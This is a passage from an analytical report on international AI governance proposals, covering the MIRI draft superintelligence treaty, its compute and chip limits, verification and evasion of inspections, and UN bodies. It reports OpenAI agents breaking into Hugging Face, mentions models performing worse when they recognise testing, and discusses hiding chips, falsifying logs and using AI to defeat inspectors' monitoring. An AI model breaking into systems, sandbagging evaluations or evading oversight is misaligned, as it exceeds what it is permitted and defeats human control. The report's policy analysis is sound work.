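Those delegates had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, which required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment. They instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that did. This supports Guerreschi's main point, since the nine-state rule allowed a strong agreement where unanimity had led to deadlock.

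But the American states had fought a war together and already shared a congress and large debts. Each had one vote at the Philadelphia convention, whatever its population or wealth. They could also put pressure on a state that stayed out. Rhode Island ratified the Constitution only in 1790, after the US Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. A group of small states could not put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

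The International Criminal Court, which Guerreschi also cites, is a better test of majority rule among modern states. Countries adopted its founding treaty in 1998 by 120 votes to seven. The treaty took effect in 2002, but the United States, China and Russia are not members. A court can still do useful work without them, but a ban on dangerous AI would fail if the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, ignored it.

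The American case is also relevant to liberty. The 1787 constitution had no bill of rights. Its opponents demanded one during the ratification debates, and the states approved it as the first ten amendments in 1791. The opponents had influence because their states could still refuse to join.

### Bayer's narrower organisation

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Judit Bayer (2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes that the EU launch an organisation that would only try to prevent AI catastrophes. Its founding agreement would not mention human rights, because governments disagree about them. Her second paper, *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, also leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation.

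States, companies, researchers and civil society groups would take part. Governments could veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement. A rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours if an AI system seemed to be getting out of control.

Bayer proposes enforcing the rules through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses an AI model. A company would need a licence to offer access to a high-risk model and could lose its access keys if it broke the rules. She also suggests that ICANN create an internet domain, .aiapi, for licensed services.

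However, an AI service would work without an .aiapi address, so governments would have to require the licence by law. Bayer accepts that people could also evade the system by copying an API or running a model privately. The licences would probably have done little to prevent the 2026 break-ins, because OpenAI was running those models itself.

The narrow mandate makes it easier to attract members. A state that censors its press could join without changing its censorship laws. Bayer hopes that members would learn to trust each other and later add optional agreements on other subjects, such as human rights.

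But the organisation Bayer proposes could not help a journalist whose government was reading her messages. It might even make the journalist's position worse, since licensing would create records of who uses powerful AI and for what. Bayer recognises that some states might use API controls for other purposes and suggests that regional agreements could stop them, but a government that wanted to misuse the controls would have little reason to sign one.

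On the other hand, an organisation with no authority over communications has no excuse to read them. A narrow mandate could therefore protect liberty better than a wide one, if the founding agreement limited who could see the records and how they could use them. Governments that would reject a privacy clause might still accept these limits to protect their companies' secrets.

### Could the organisation become oppressive?

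The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), defined a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, as long as it could defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. Bostrom thought that a singleton could prevent arms races and other disasters, but that if it went bad, so would the whole of civilisation.

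In a text submitted to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the Trustless Computing Association cites Bostrom and says that the organisation it proposes may become a "beneficial, federal, democratic and resilient singleton".

The economist Bryan Caplan explained in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why he feared a world government. Totalitarian governments have usually ended because they lost a war or because a new leader relaxed control. Free countries also showed people under such governments that life could be better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours.

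Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000 at 5 per cent. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one country was left. The figures are guesses, but they show how important he thought it was for some places to remain outside the government's control.

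Guerreschi's organisation would be much less than a world government, because its members would remain separate countries with their own armies. But the threat to liberty would grow if it succeeded. A dozen small states with a laboratory would pose little threat, but if the United States and China joined, the organisation could have the only advanced AI, a ban on competitors and the help of the world's strongest intelligence agencies.

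It could also change its goals. The laboratory's plan allows the organisation to relax its safety limits, or deliberately release a superintelligence, if it decides this is best for humanity. In the Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications*, Guerreschi suggests that a few states, companies and intelligence agencies may need to enforce temporary emergency measures before a wider organisation is ready. These groups might not want to give up those powers later.

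Guerreschi admits that his organisation could become a global dictatorship. He replies that a few companies and states already control AI and communications, and that a treaty would make existing surveillance more accountable. Yet his safety agency would extend that surveillance to AI researchers and data centres. A better argument for his plan is that whoever wins an AI race might become a singleton anyway, with no constitution to restrain it. That argument works only if a constitution could restrain his organisation.

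### Which safeguards have worked?

Under the principle of **subsidiarity**, the organisation would take only the decisions that states, communities and individuals could not reliably take for themselves. The EU has had a similar rule since 1993, but its Court of Justice never struck down a law for breaking it in the next 30 years. National parliaments can make the European Commission reconsider a proposed law if enough of them object. They had done so three times by 2016, and the Commission withdrew only one of the proposals. The organisation could easily argue that AI safety required central control.

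Separate agencies restrain each other only if they answer to different people. Guerreschi's three agencies would share a governing structure, so the same majority could control all of them. An independent court has a better record. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism whose assets states had to freeze. He had no fair way to contest the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on his assets in 2008. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the following year to review such cases, and the committee removed Kadi from the list in 2012. Guerreschi's treaty would need a similarly independent court, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits in national courts.

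**Citizen oversight.** ICANN let internet users around the world elect five of its directors in 2000. About 34,000 people voted, a tiny share of those online, and ICANN abandoned the elections two years later. The European Parliament, which citizens have elected directly since 1979, has done much better. It can block most EU laws and dismiss the Commission. In Guerreschi's assembly, elected and randomly chosen citizens would make up a quarter of the delegates. If each delegate had one vote, the citizens could not block a decision alone, even if decisions required a two-thirds majority.

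**Regular reviews.** The UN Charter required governments to consider holding a review conference after ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it never has. Guerreschi's treaty would therefore need to set a review date that members could not postpone.

Guerreschi would also make it very hard for a state to leave. This would discourage members from quitting to build banned AI, but it would remove one of the few remaining checks if the organisation became oppressive. The treaty could instead let states leave the shared communications system freely and make only the AI ban hard to quit.

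### The hardest test: lawful access

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation have the keys to read it, so a company cannot hand over the messages even if a court orders it. Many police forces want "lawful access", a way to read encrypted data with legal permission. Guerreschi's security agency would have to protect people from spies while giving the police lawful access.

The Trustless Computing Association's *Calls for lawful access mechanisms, the need for much better IT security* (2020) calls privacy and lawful access a "both or neither" challenge that the same safeguards could solve. The association proposes voluntary escrow, in which a third party holds users' keys and data. According to the association's *Why building a new democratic digital media platform is key*, the system would split the keys among secure rooms in several relatively neutral countries. Investigators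 would have to come in person, and local requests would need the approval of five randomly chosen citizens.

If each of the five citizens independently had a 50 per cent chance of approving an abusive request, all five would approve it only about 3 per cent of the time. If officials misled or frightened them so that each had a 90 per cent chance of approving it, the request would succeed 59 per cent of the time. The panel would therefore work worst in countries where officials mislead or frighten citizens, which is where people most need it.

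Splitting the keys has a similar weakness. If spies have a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each of three rooms and need all three, their chance of success is 1 in 8,000. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw opens all three rooms, the overall risk is slightly above 1 per cent.

Spies have exploited interception systems before. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception function in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The US government tried split keys in 1993 with the Clipper chip, but a researcher found a flaw in the chip the following year, and few people bought phones that used it.

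Criminal gangs use encrypted phones, so there is still a case for lawful access. If companies cannot provide it, governments may demand it one company at a time. Lear (2025), in *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore*, discusses a British order for Apple to provide access to users' stored data. However, the cryptographer Bart Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, points out that limited data supports the police's argument. He cites a report that there were far fewer locked phones in 2017 than the FBI's figure of 7,800. Police also read messages on EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted networks popular with criminals, without a built-in access system.

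CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, reported that the European Commission planned a 2026 roadmap for ways to read encrypted data without harming cybersecurity or fundamental rights. But in *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), CERT.at warned that people could evade any such system as long as they were free to write or download their own software. Criminals will choose another service if access is voluntary, but to make it compulsory, governments will have to control what software people run, which would be a much greater threat to liberty.

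An international agency would also have to decide whose warrants to accept. Guerreschi would admit states regardless of their political system. If the agency accepted every request that was legal in the requesting country, it could help Uganda prosecute people for same-sex relations. If it refused some of these requests, it would have to judge its members' laws, and some states would leave or never join.

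Bayer's organisation avoids this problem by staying out of communications. Guerreschi could avoid most of it by limiting his security agency to equipment for negotiators and inspectors, with no access system. Other people would get less protection from spyware, but the agency would not hold their keys.

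## A verified halt to superintelligence: the MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants everyone to stop building it, whereas Bayer would license powerful AI and Guerreschi would build it in a shared laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using the AI they already have.

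The draft is a response to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. Developers train models instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully explain how the models behave. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built this way could well kill everyone. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments regulate nuclear power to avoid far smaller risks. But estimates of this risk are a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower.

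Most of the agreement's articles also appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The two drafts set almost the same technical limits but differ greatly on who should be in charge.

### How much training would remain legal

The draft limits AI mainly by the amount of compute that goes into training it.

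| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

A developer seeking approval would have to submit its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. The developer could use only training techniques from an approved list, and the coalition's technical staff could pause training if the model showed worrying abilities. The staff could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

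These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number because they don't know how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

### Why sixteen chips

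The limits would be hard to enforce if people could train models on computers that inspectors did not know about. The draft would therefore require owners to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Big data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored centre and use them remotely.

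If each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, sixteen chips deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about 5 years

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore reach the size that requires approval in under three weeks, but would need about five years to reach the banned size. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

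People could also combine small clusters over the internet. A hundred sets of 16 chips would cost about 50 million dollars and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if the connection didn't slow them down, though in practice it would slow them a lot. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. Because inspectors would struggle to find such clusters, the draft also restricts research that would make this kind of training easier.

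### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what previously took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slightly more than outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The limit on chips would have to shrink at the same rate to restrict AI capabilities to the same degree. It would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually governments would need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues say might be impossible and would in any case be wrong.

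The threefold figure is uncertain. The 2024 study behind it estimated that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, this range would make 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in early 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, which would put the three-year equivalent at 6.4 × 10²⁵. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute requirement by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own.

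If governments took three years to negotiate the treaty, the limit could be far too loose on the day it took effect. The organisation's director-general could tighten the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

The treaty could not recall copies of models that developers have already released. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which both took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would stop people from training these models much further, but removing a model's safety guardrails takes so little compute that it would usually fall below every limit in the draft. The longer governments wait, the more capable the released models will be.

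Scher and colleagues concede that if a model is already dangerous to run, limits on training are not enough. Governments would also have to control inference (running a trained model), which would require much more intrusive monitoring. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not capable enough to need such controls. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models OpenAI had already trained, so that incident falls largely outside the draft's controls.

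### Banning research

A compute limit can last only if algorithms stop improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training on scattered computers, advances in making AI chips and more efficient chip designs. An international office would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

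Each country would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical skills. The harsher draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research into any kind of AI other than machine learning and let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

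The ban would restrict speech as well as experiments. Scher and colleagues point to a 1946 American law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech.

Another of MIRI's precedents is a better argument against the ban. Until 1996 the United States used its arms export rules to hold back private companies' use of encryption. Those rules delayed the spread of technology that journalists and dissidents now rely on, and a ban on AI research could cause similar harms that nobody can foresee.

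Officials would also find it hard to separate safety research from capability research. Researchers developed training with human feedback, for example, partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots far more useful. A cautious official might have banned it, so a halt meant to give alignment researchers more time could block some of their work.

The ban would be hardest to enforce against a few people looking for a new approach to AI on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit this but expect most researchers to obey the law and want normal careers. The ban would probably slow research a great deal, as they expect, even if some continued in secret. It is less clear that slow progress would be safe for decades, because one large discovery could make small, unmonitored clusters dangerous.

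### A council of two

The United States and China would be the only founding members of the Executive Council. Both would have to agree to every decision, including whether to add members. They would appoint the director-general, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Together they could also amend the treaty without the consent of its other members.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can react quickly to new technology and that no halt can work without the two leading AI powers. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

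The agreement would greatly limit the sovereignty of countries other than the United States and China. A Japanese company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector in its building. The technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to the American and Chinese governments. In return, Japan could keep its large chip clusters and go on buying AI chips, which the coalition would deny to countries that stayed out.

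The version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would give an International Superintelligence Agency a council of 15, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. It would decide by majority and keep details of approved training runs confidential unless it found a violation. This design would be fairer to smaller countries and harder for two governments to capture, but any member could block an amendment, which is a poor fit for a fast-moving technology.

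### Responding to a breach

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can ask for an explanation, which the other must provide within five days. The council can then order extra monitoring, demand that the accused give up chips, or call for sanctions. But since every decision needs the consent of both founders, the United States and China, either could block a finding against itself.

The draft lets any member act alone as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence can sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must explain its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

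The same provision covers countries that never joined and so never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether that right covers threats that are not imminent, and nobody knows how far a given training run is from superintelligence. They also cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but nuclear inspectors lost most of their access as a result of those strikes.

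The threat of force is least believable against the United States and China, because bombing either country's data centres could start a nuclear war. In the earlier game, the penalty c is high for a small country but doubtful for these two, which matter most. Their agreement would depend mainly on how much they fear superintelligence (D) and how much they trust each other to hold back (q), and verification could raise that trust. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

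### Leaving the treaty

A member could leave with a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, it would have to remove or disable all its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the supervision of the remaining members. After leaving, it could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying with this. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as kill switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such controls would make it much harder to leave the treaty. But a foreign government could also use them during an unrelated dispute to cripple hospitals and businesses that rely on AI, and hackers would try to take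 control of them.

### Following the chips

Inspectors would follow AI chips from production to use:

1. They would start at the factories. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would monitor each stage of manufacture and then track the chips until someone installed them in a declared data centre. To find older chips, they would check several years of sales records.
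2. Each country would give the coalition a register of its covered clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It would need permission to move chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had confirmed their destruction.
3. Inspectors would visit the declared sites to count the chips. If they suspected a hidden site, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to let them in within 24 hours. The limit would be 20 such visits per country each year. The inspected country could reject individual inspectors, and the United States and China could each veto an inspection.
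4. At declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the work that the operator had declared.
5. Intelligence agencies would look for whatever the declarations left out. They could use satellite images, intercepted communications and informants, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

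The third step is weaker than it looks because the suspected superpower could stop a challenge inspection with a single vote. Stopping one is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem by letting a majority approve an inspection. Under the MIRI paper's rules, Washington and Beijing would have to rely on permanent inspectors at each other's declared sites and on their own spies.

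Inspectors can check a large data centre without watching every chip by rerunning some of its declared work. Suppose an operator divides its log into short intervals and falsifies 5 per cent of them to hide a banned training run. If inspectors rerun 50 randomly chosen intervals and always recognise a false one, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching the operator. However, this check does not cover undeclared chips.

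### How many missing chips would matter

The next table shows how long different numbers of hidden H100s would take to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and to complete a run a thousand times larger. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
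| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. If only 1,000 of these chips, 1 per cent of the lower figure, stayed hidden and ended up in one place, they could be used to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Verification therefore can't guarantee that nobody will exceed the limit.

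The agreement has a much better chance of stopping very large runs than smaller ones. A thousand hidden chips would need 32 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and 100,000 would be hard to hide from satellites because the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, little more than a powerful electric shower. The low limit leaves a wide safety margin if some cheating goes undetected, as long as algorithms don't improve so much that 10²⁴ FLOP becomes dangerous.

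The table also applies to declared data centres. The operator of a centre with 100,000 H100s could break the limit in three hours, so an inspection every few months would be useless. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously or make sure that nobody could use them for training.

### What works now and what needs development

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Work now for centres with about 10,000 H100s or more | Do not show what the chips are doing |
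| Monitoring chip factories | Feasible now, because there are few of them | Misses older chips, and China is building its own supply chain |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Could start now | Expensive, and puts company and military secrets at risk |
| Slow cables between chips | Could block most training with 2025 algorithms | New algorithms may need less bandwidth |
| Controls built into chips | Weak versions within months, strong ones in two to five years | Factories must then make new chips or adapt old ones |
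| Monitoring inference | Companies already do some | Nobody knows how reliable it is |

The slow cables work because chips training a model constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a finished model exchange much less. A data centre with slow connections could still answer users' questions but would be very bad at training a new model.

A 2024 report estimated that strong chip controls would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress by late 2025, so they restarted the count from then. Adapting existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. Scher and colleagues think a treaty could start sooner if inspectors stayed in the data centres, and that owners should switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

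The paper expresses less certainty about the smallest clusters. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register everything above 16 H100s, but the timetable in the paper's appendix allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100. The longer period is more realistic because police would be looking for equipment that fits in a small room, and some owners would have a strong reason to hide it.

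*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that withstand highly capable AI. A government that wanted to cheat might use a model like those behind the Hugging Face break-in to find flaws in inspectors' cameras or in the chips' security. The paper also lists methods that researchers need to start developing early for them to work later.

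### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, including medical and scientific advances that might save many lives. The United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and companies and investors would lose money.

They also concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to put AI infrastructure in fewer places, monitor training and track researchers. They suggest keeping those powers narrow and public and sharing control among several countries. But their main reply is that the present race threatens liberty more. They say that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power.

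This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon. If it is a long way off, the treaty would create a surveillance system to prevent something that was not imminent. Sharing control would also provide little protection at first, because one of the two founding governments already runs extensive censorship and surveillance.

The halt could last a long time. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it after alignment researchers have had years of successful results and experts agree that their methods work. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first. Either founder could keep the ban in place by refusing to change it, even if most other members thought it was no longer needed.

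A shorter or more limited agreement would be less burdensome. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough. They also describe a gradual path for governments not ready for the full treaty. The United States and China could begin with a joint declaration, then tell each other confidentially about their most important AI systems and data centres, and test inspection methods before agreeing to any limits.

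### The public case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, made a shorter version of the argument in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international ban. He thinks export controls and voluntary tests before release are far from enough because the leading companies are openly trying to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

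Miotti thinks that governments could enforce a ban with existing tools, because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. He describes how the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, he says members could respond with sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation, but he does not call for military strikes. He warns that within a few years AI might need so little computing power that monitoring would become impossible.

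He also argues that the idea has broad political support. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the threat and asked for binding limits. The idea appeals to people with very different politics, but none of them could commit the US or Chinese government to a treaty.

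The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise such bans. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, leaving people time to adapt. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile, and they would rather strengthen defences against particular harms such as cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to carry out than to stop, and that even defences that eventually work can arrive too late.

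The Trump administration objects to the remedy on other grounds. It rejects global governance of AI, and David Sacks's complaint about Chinese competition would apply much more strongly to an American ban that came before a treaty. Miotti's plan starts with such a ban, which might persuade China that the United States was serious. But it would also give up a bargaining chip before China had promised anything, much as Gromyko's plan would have given up the American bombs in 1946.

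Miotti compares scepticism about his treaty to past doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, and points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, fear of retaliation probably explains much of that record, and the non-proliferation treaty let the strongest powers keep their bombs. A ban on superintelligence would require those powers to give up a technology they do not yet have and that many of their officials still expect to give them an advantage.

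## The United Nations bodies on AI and the call for a new institution

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are much weaker than a treaty to ban superintelligence or otherwise control frontier AI, and the UN is not negotiating one. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members to consider an institution with more power. The US government rejects global governance of AI, and its reasons apply to most of the proposals in the earlier sections.

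### Forty scientists and a yearly meeting

The General Assembly created both bodies in resolution A/RES/79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and don't represent their governments. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's benefits, risks and effects in a report that should be useful to governments without telling them what to do. They can also write shorter briefs. Military AI is outside their mandate.

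Anyone could apply to join the panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 of the more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, although two of the experts were American. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so members must come from at least 20 countries. They must declare conflicts of interest, and UN staff cannot serve. These rules make it hard for one company or government to capture the panel.

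The panel presented its first report in July. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports that Guterres later summed up the findings by saying that guardrails were "trailing capabilities". In September the panel published a brief on AI agents that described the Hugging Face attack. A November brief covered countries' ability to test AI themselves. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A laboratory that tests its model mainly in English could miss these problems.

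The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes its purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. The first meeting took place over two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary themselves, so it does not commit any government to anything.

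In January the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue produce a roadmap, with a shared framework for testing frontier models and agreed thresholds for disclosing information about them. That work now falls to later meetings. The next is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings on the most important subjects.

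The Dialogue's main achievement so far is its broad attendance. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) cites a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI. This is hard to take literally, since the General Assembly had passed resolutions on AI in 2024, but most of these countries had clearly had little say elsewhere. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the same openness makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum that every country will accept.

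### What the two bodies cannot do

The panel has only the weakest of the eight powers a global body could hold, the power to assess evidence, and the Dialogue has none. Neither body can demand a company's documents, test a model without permission or punish anyone. If an OpenAI agent entered another country's health portal tomorrow, the company would have no duty to tell the UN. Because the panel summarises existing research, its account of the Hugging Face attack could draw only on what OpenAI and outside investigators had disclosed.

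Like the observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed, the two bodies could affect how governments see the danger and each other, but they could not deter cheating. Weak bodies can still lead to stronger ones. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and states adopted a climate treaty in 1992. But an authoritative report and a treaty were not enough to stop global emissions from rising for decades afterwards.

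### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

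**Setting standards** would mean agreeing on what developers must test and how. Two laboratories can now claim that a model is safe after running different tests. A common standard would let governments compare the results.

**Enabling verification** could mean sending the institution's own inspectors into laboratories, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, or only training and accrediting national testers and helping them check each other's work. The word "enable" fits the second reading better, and governments would find that arrangement easier to accept. But a country that wanted to protect its companies could then tell its testers to be lenient.

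**Convening states** at an agreed threshold would let governments meet before an accident forces them to. For example, they might agree to meet whenever a model succeeded in at least half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent would still score below half by chance in about 13 per cent of tests with 100 attacks, but in less than 0.1 per cent of tests with 1,000. A longer test would not help if the model performed worse whenever it recognised that it was being tested, or if the developer never reported the score.

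Leaders from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed at the launch. The national signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories.

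The text commits its signatories to very little, since states could "explore" an institution and decide against it. It does not specify the thresholds, who would measure them, or what governments would have to do once they met. It also does not cover membership, voting or funding, or settle whether the institution could examine models that companies use only internally, like those in the 2026 break-ins.

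The General Assembly could create the institution by a vote, as it did with the panel, but it would then have no right to enter a laboratory. A treaty could grant the institution that right, but only in countries that ratified it.

### Frontier AI at the Security Council

Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the session. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who briefed the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons more accessible.

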